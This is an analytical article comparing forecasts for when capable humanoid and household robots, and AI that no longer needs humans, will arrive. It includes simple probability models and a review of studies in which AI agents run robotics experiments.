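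Levine's forecast is for a demanding event, in which an owner tells a robot once that dinner is at six, that laundry has to be ready on Saturday and that it should ask about the shopping every Monday, and the robot then does all this for six months or a year. He was reluctant to give a date and did so only when Patel asked whether it was more or less than five years away. Levine answered that five was a good median. Just before, he had called a single-digit number of years reasonable if researchers were "a bit lucky and everything kind of goes as planned". A median should also allow for bad luck, so 2030 may be closer to his date for a project that goes well than to a true median.

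Musk kept the same date but changed what he expected to happen by then. At Davos in January, he expected public sales by the end of 2027, once the robot was very reliable and safe and "you can basically ask it to do anything you'd like" (transcript in Gigafact, *By the end of next year I think would be selling humanoid*, 2026). By October he was promising deliveries to companies for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). In December he expected a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). This is a considerably weaker prediction, because a factory customer can put up with much more than a household can.

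Musk has missed targets for Optimus before. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 of the robots that year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). A year later, the robots were doing only some basic tasks in Tesla's own factory. Musk also has an unusually direct financial interest in the robot. He can receive all of a pay plan worth almost $1 trillion only if Tesla delivers a million Optimus robots within 10 years, according to Gold's *Elon Musk is betting Tesla’s future isn’t about cars at all* (2026).

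When asked how long humanoids would take to match human-level ability, Huang answered "This year", according to TechSpot (2026), which also notes that Nvidia profits from advances in robotics. His forecast is the hardest to score because he didn't say which abilities he meant. In November, Nvidia's vice-president for robotics, Deepu Talla, told reporters in Seoul that very precise manipulation with five fingers still needed considerable research and innovation because robots' "brains" weren't good enough (iNews24, 2026). If "human-level ability" includes hands, Talla's remark nearly rules out Huang's date.

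The people who build robots know the most about them, so their commercial interests don't make their forecasts wrong. But some forecasts would hurt their businesses more than others. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports Hurst's estimate of 10 years for homes. That estimate does his company little harm because it sells to warehouses and factories. Doubts about humanoids also suit Brooks's warehouse-robot company.

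### What each forecaster counts as unsolved

None of these people sorted obstacles into engineering and open problems, so some entries below are inferences from what they said.

| Forecaster | Engineering | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Apparently everything | None stated |
| Musk | AI, hands, gears, wear, mass production | None stated |
| Gajewski | Combining skilled movements into long tasks | Perhaps reliable dexterity, though he expects it soon |
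| Levine | The basic methods of learning and perception | Combining them into a robot with common sense that keeps learning |
| Hurst | Simple jobs such as moving bins | Useful work in homes; he rejects the idea that more data is the answer |
| Brooks | Wheels and simple grippers | Dexterity guided by touch, and safe walking |
| Cotra | Mass production; automation of profitable jobs | Sufficiently general robot "brains"; she is unsure about hands |
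| Lee | Mass production once a good prototype exists | A body as skilled, durable and easy to maintain as a person's |

Musk lists much the same obstacles as the skeptics. On the October call he said Tesla was still working on problems with the AI's design. He called the hand the main hardware issue, because fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, even though they can't heal as skin does. The robot also mustn't wear out after a month. He expects to solve all this in about a year, partly by having 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Brooks sees some of the same obstacles but expects robot hands to remain far behind human ones for at least a decade.

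Gajewski, like Gervet, expects general AI models to handle long tasks once a robot can perform skilled movements reliably, Hindustan Times reports. He doesn't explain how robots will achieve that reliability, but his date depends on it, because assembling a robot means handling cables, connectors and tiny screws.

### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Forecasters disagree most widely about when "self-sufficient AI" will arrive. The term means AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to go on increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, and Lee, who writes Understanding AI, discuss it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a dialogue in the magazine *Asterisk*.

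Lee predicts a late date mainly because physical products take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the dialogue, he watched Starship's robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but the company has grown more slowly than he expected. He suspects that thin profits and the work of maintaining the robots limited its growth. He thinks self-sufficient AI first requires a prototype robot with all the physical abilities of a person, and that it would then take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

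Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If she is right, factories are already making many of the necessary bodies, and better software could quickly make them useful. She asked Lee whether they should extrapolate production if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing is predictable once it has started. But a company that makes 10,000 robots in its first year and doubles output annually will have made only about 10 million after ten years. That might be enough for Cotra, who talks of millions of bodies, but it is a tenth of Lee's lower figure.

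Lee also doubts that we can learn much about repairs from production figures. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth having, however many the factory makes. He compares the human body to a bird. Nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency, even though aeroplanes are in some ways much more sophisticated than birds. A hand that works for decades and heals its own cuts may likewise require a different kind of technology.

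They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects AI to become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

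Forecasts also depend on the small part of each job that machines can't do. Lee expects specialized robots to do 95% to 99% of the work, with people nearby to do the rest. Those people would be scattered across the world, because a mine in Chile that needs a person needs one on site. Cotra asked whether only thousands of people might be enough to sustain an AI civilization, and Lee thought the number was more likely to be in the millions or higher. But he agreed that a society in which AI directs willing people through earpieces could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, so his and Cotra's dates for that easier event might be closer.

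Cotra's forecast covers more than robots. She thinks very intelligent AI might skip humanoids and direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody has shown how to do this, and Lee thinks developing a method might take decades. Still, this possibility means a forecaster could accept everything Lee says about humanoids and give an earlier date than he does.

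### A model with two paths

A simple model shows how a disagreement about open problems turns into a disagreement about dates. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a probability *q* that present methods are enough for a useful household robot, in which case engineers need 8 years to finish it. Otherwise someone must first make a discovery, which has a constant chance of arriving at rate *r* per year, and the 8 years of engineering start after that. For any time *t* of at least 8 years, the probability that the robot exists is

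*P(t) = q + (1 − q)(1 − e^(−r(t − 8)))*

With *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.05, the chance within 10 years is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 37%.

| Chance that present methods suffice (*q*) | Discoveries per year (*r*) | Chance within 10 years | Median | Time to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 73% | 8 years | 30 years |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 37% | 15 years | 47 years |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 53% | 10 years | 18 years |

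Forecasters in the first two rows agree about how long the engineering takes and how often discoveries happen, but not about whether a discovery is necessary. That single disagreement moves the median date by seven years and the 90% date by seventeen.

The long tail of possible dates comes from the wait for a discovery. An eight-year engineering project has two years left after six years of work. But if a discovery has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected wait is still 20 years after six years without it, because the model assumes the chance stays the same. Real research rules out some dead ends, but a team can't tell how many are left.

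The optimist's forecast in the first row also changes abruptly if year 8 passes without a robot. That would mean present methods weren't enough, and the median would move from year 8 to about year 22. The optimist didn't necessarily reason badly, since the forecast always included a 30% chance of a long delay. But anyone who had heard only the median would be badly surprised, so forecasters should also give the date by which they are 90% sure the robot will exist.

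Engineering time is uncertain too. Musk told investors in 2026 that it was "literally impossible to predict" how fast Tesla could expand production, since the company has to get more than 10,000 unique items in Optimus right (IBTimes UK's *Tesla Growth Warning* (2026)). If the model used a range of 5 to 15 years instead of exactly 8, the optimist's date would slip gradually rather than all at once, but the distribution would still have its tail.

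Lee's answers fit a version of this model quite well. Suppose there is a 15% chance that nobody ever builds his human-like prototype, and that mass production follows 15 years after the prototype. His median of 50 years then implies that the prototype arrives at a rate of about 2.5% a year, an average wait of 40 years. The same numbers give about a 10% chance within 20 years, close to his "less than 10%". Cotra's forecast needs very different numbers. With 8 years of engineering and *r* = 0.05, present methods would need at least a 45% chance of being enough. If the engineering took more than 10 years, her forecast could be right only through another route, such as her tiny machines.

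### Why multiplying the chances can mislead

Forecasters often list the obstacles, estimate the probability that each will be solved by a given date, and multiply those probabilities. Suppose a household robot needs better hands, generalization and long-term planning, and each has a 50% chance of being ready in 10 years. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

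But one advance might help with all three obstacles. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a much better learning method, and each obstacle has a 95% chance of being solved with it and a 20% chance without it. Each obstacle still has a 50% chance overall (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2), but the chance of solving all three is now 0.4 × 0.95³ + 0.6 × 0.2³, or about 35%. A forecaster who assumed the obstacles were independent would estimate 12.5% (0.5³), just over a third of that.

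When any one of several approaches would be enough, treating them as independent has the opposite effect and makes success look too likely. With the same numbers, linking three approaches lowers the chance that at least one works from 87.5% to about 69%. Cotra's two routes to self-sufficient AI are linked because both become more likely if AI becomes much more intelligent.

Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another. Lee suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. The robot then wouldn't need to pass every item on the list, so multiplying the probabilities would again give too low an answer.

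### Can AI speed up the discovery?

Cotra's 10-year forecast assumes that AI will become much more intelligent while companies automate both software and physical work. If AI also does robotics research, *r* could rise. In the model, raising *r* from 0.05 to 0.2 shortens the pessimist's median from 15 years to 10.

The best reason to expect AI agents to speed up robotics research is that much of it happens on a computer. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) points out that learning programs already improve a robot's behaviour automatically, but a person still has to interpret failures, choose what to try next, manage long jobs and remember what didn't work. An AI agent can do these things overnight, and many copies can work at once. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent carried out most of the research steps over fourteen rounds of simulated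 experiments on four-legged walking. A person still set the general direction, and the study does not claim that agents can solve such problems in general.

The main objection is that robots have to try things in the real world, and faster thinking by researchers doesn't speed up those trials. Suppose half the time in a project goes to coding and analysis and half to physical experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Applied to *r*, this would bring the pessimist's median forward from 15 years to about 12. Some hardware tests are slower still. Engineers can speed up a wire-bending test, but they can't find out in an afternoon how a robot hand wears over a year in a greasy kitchen.

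In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested AI coding agents as researchers on real robots. The team came from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley and included both Jim Fan and Ken Goldberg. People first helped the agents set up each task. The agents wrote safety limits, a program to return the objects to their starting positions, and another to check for success. They developed the success check from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The agents then worked alone, reading papers, changing the training code, running the robot, studying the recordings and trying again.

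The agents developed control programs that succeeded 99% of the time at tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. On the pin task, they reached a perfect score sooner than a leading method that relies on human help. Their notes on the pin task also helped them with a new one, fitting graphics cards into a motherboard. This is progress because people usually spend a lot of time resetting scenes and adjusting the training.

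But the robot could retry up to eight times after a failure, so the 99% figure doesn't rule out frequent misses. If its attempts were independent, a robot with only about a 40% chance of success on each attempt would also reach 99%. The robots did learn from seeing their own failures, though, and recovery is useful in practice.

All three agents that the team compared solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied from one trial to the next. These agents ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones might do better. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the block task only from about five hours to two. Each robot spent more time idle while its agent read the others' work, and the cost of running the AI rose much faster than the number of robots.

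Xiao and colleagues also had the agents choose and combine known methods, such as imitation and reinforcement learning. The results are so far good evidence that AI can shorten engineering work on narrow tasks, but only weak evidence that it can discover whatever a robot would need to find a key in a pocket by touch. The agents are also better suited to tasks whose success a camera can check, such as putting a pin in a hole, than to helping someone out of bed, where a failed trial could injure them.

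For the pessimist with *q* = 0.3, the forecast depends heavily on which kind of work AI speeds up. If AI halves the engineering time to 4 years and leaves *r* at 0.05, the median falls from 15 years to 11, almost as much as if discoveries came four times as often. But the 90% date falls only from 47 years to 43, while discoveries coming four times as often would bring it down to 18.
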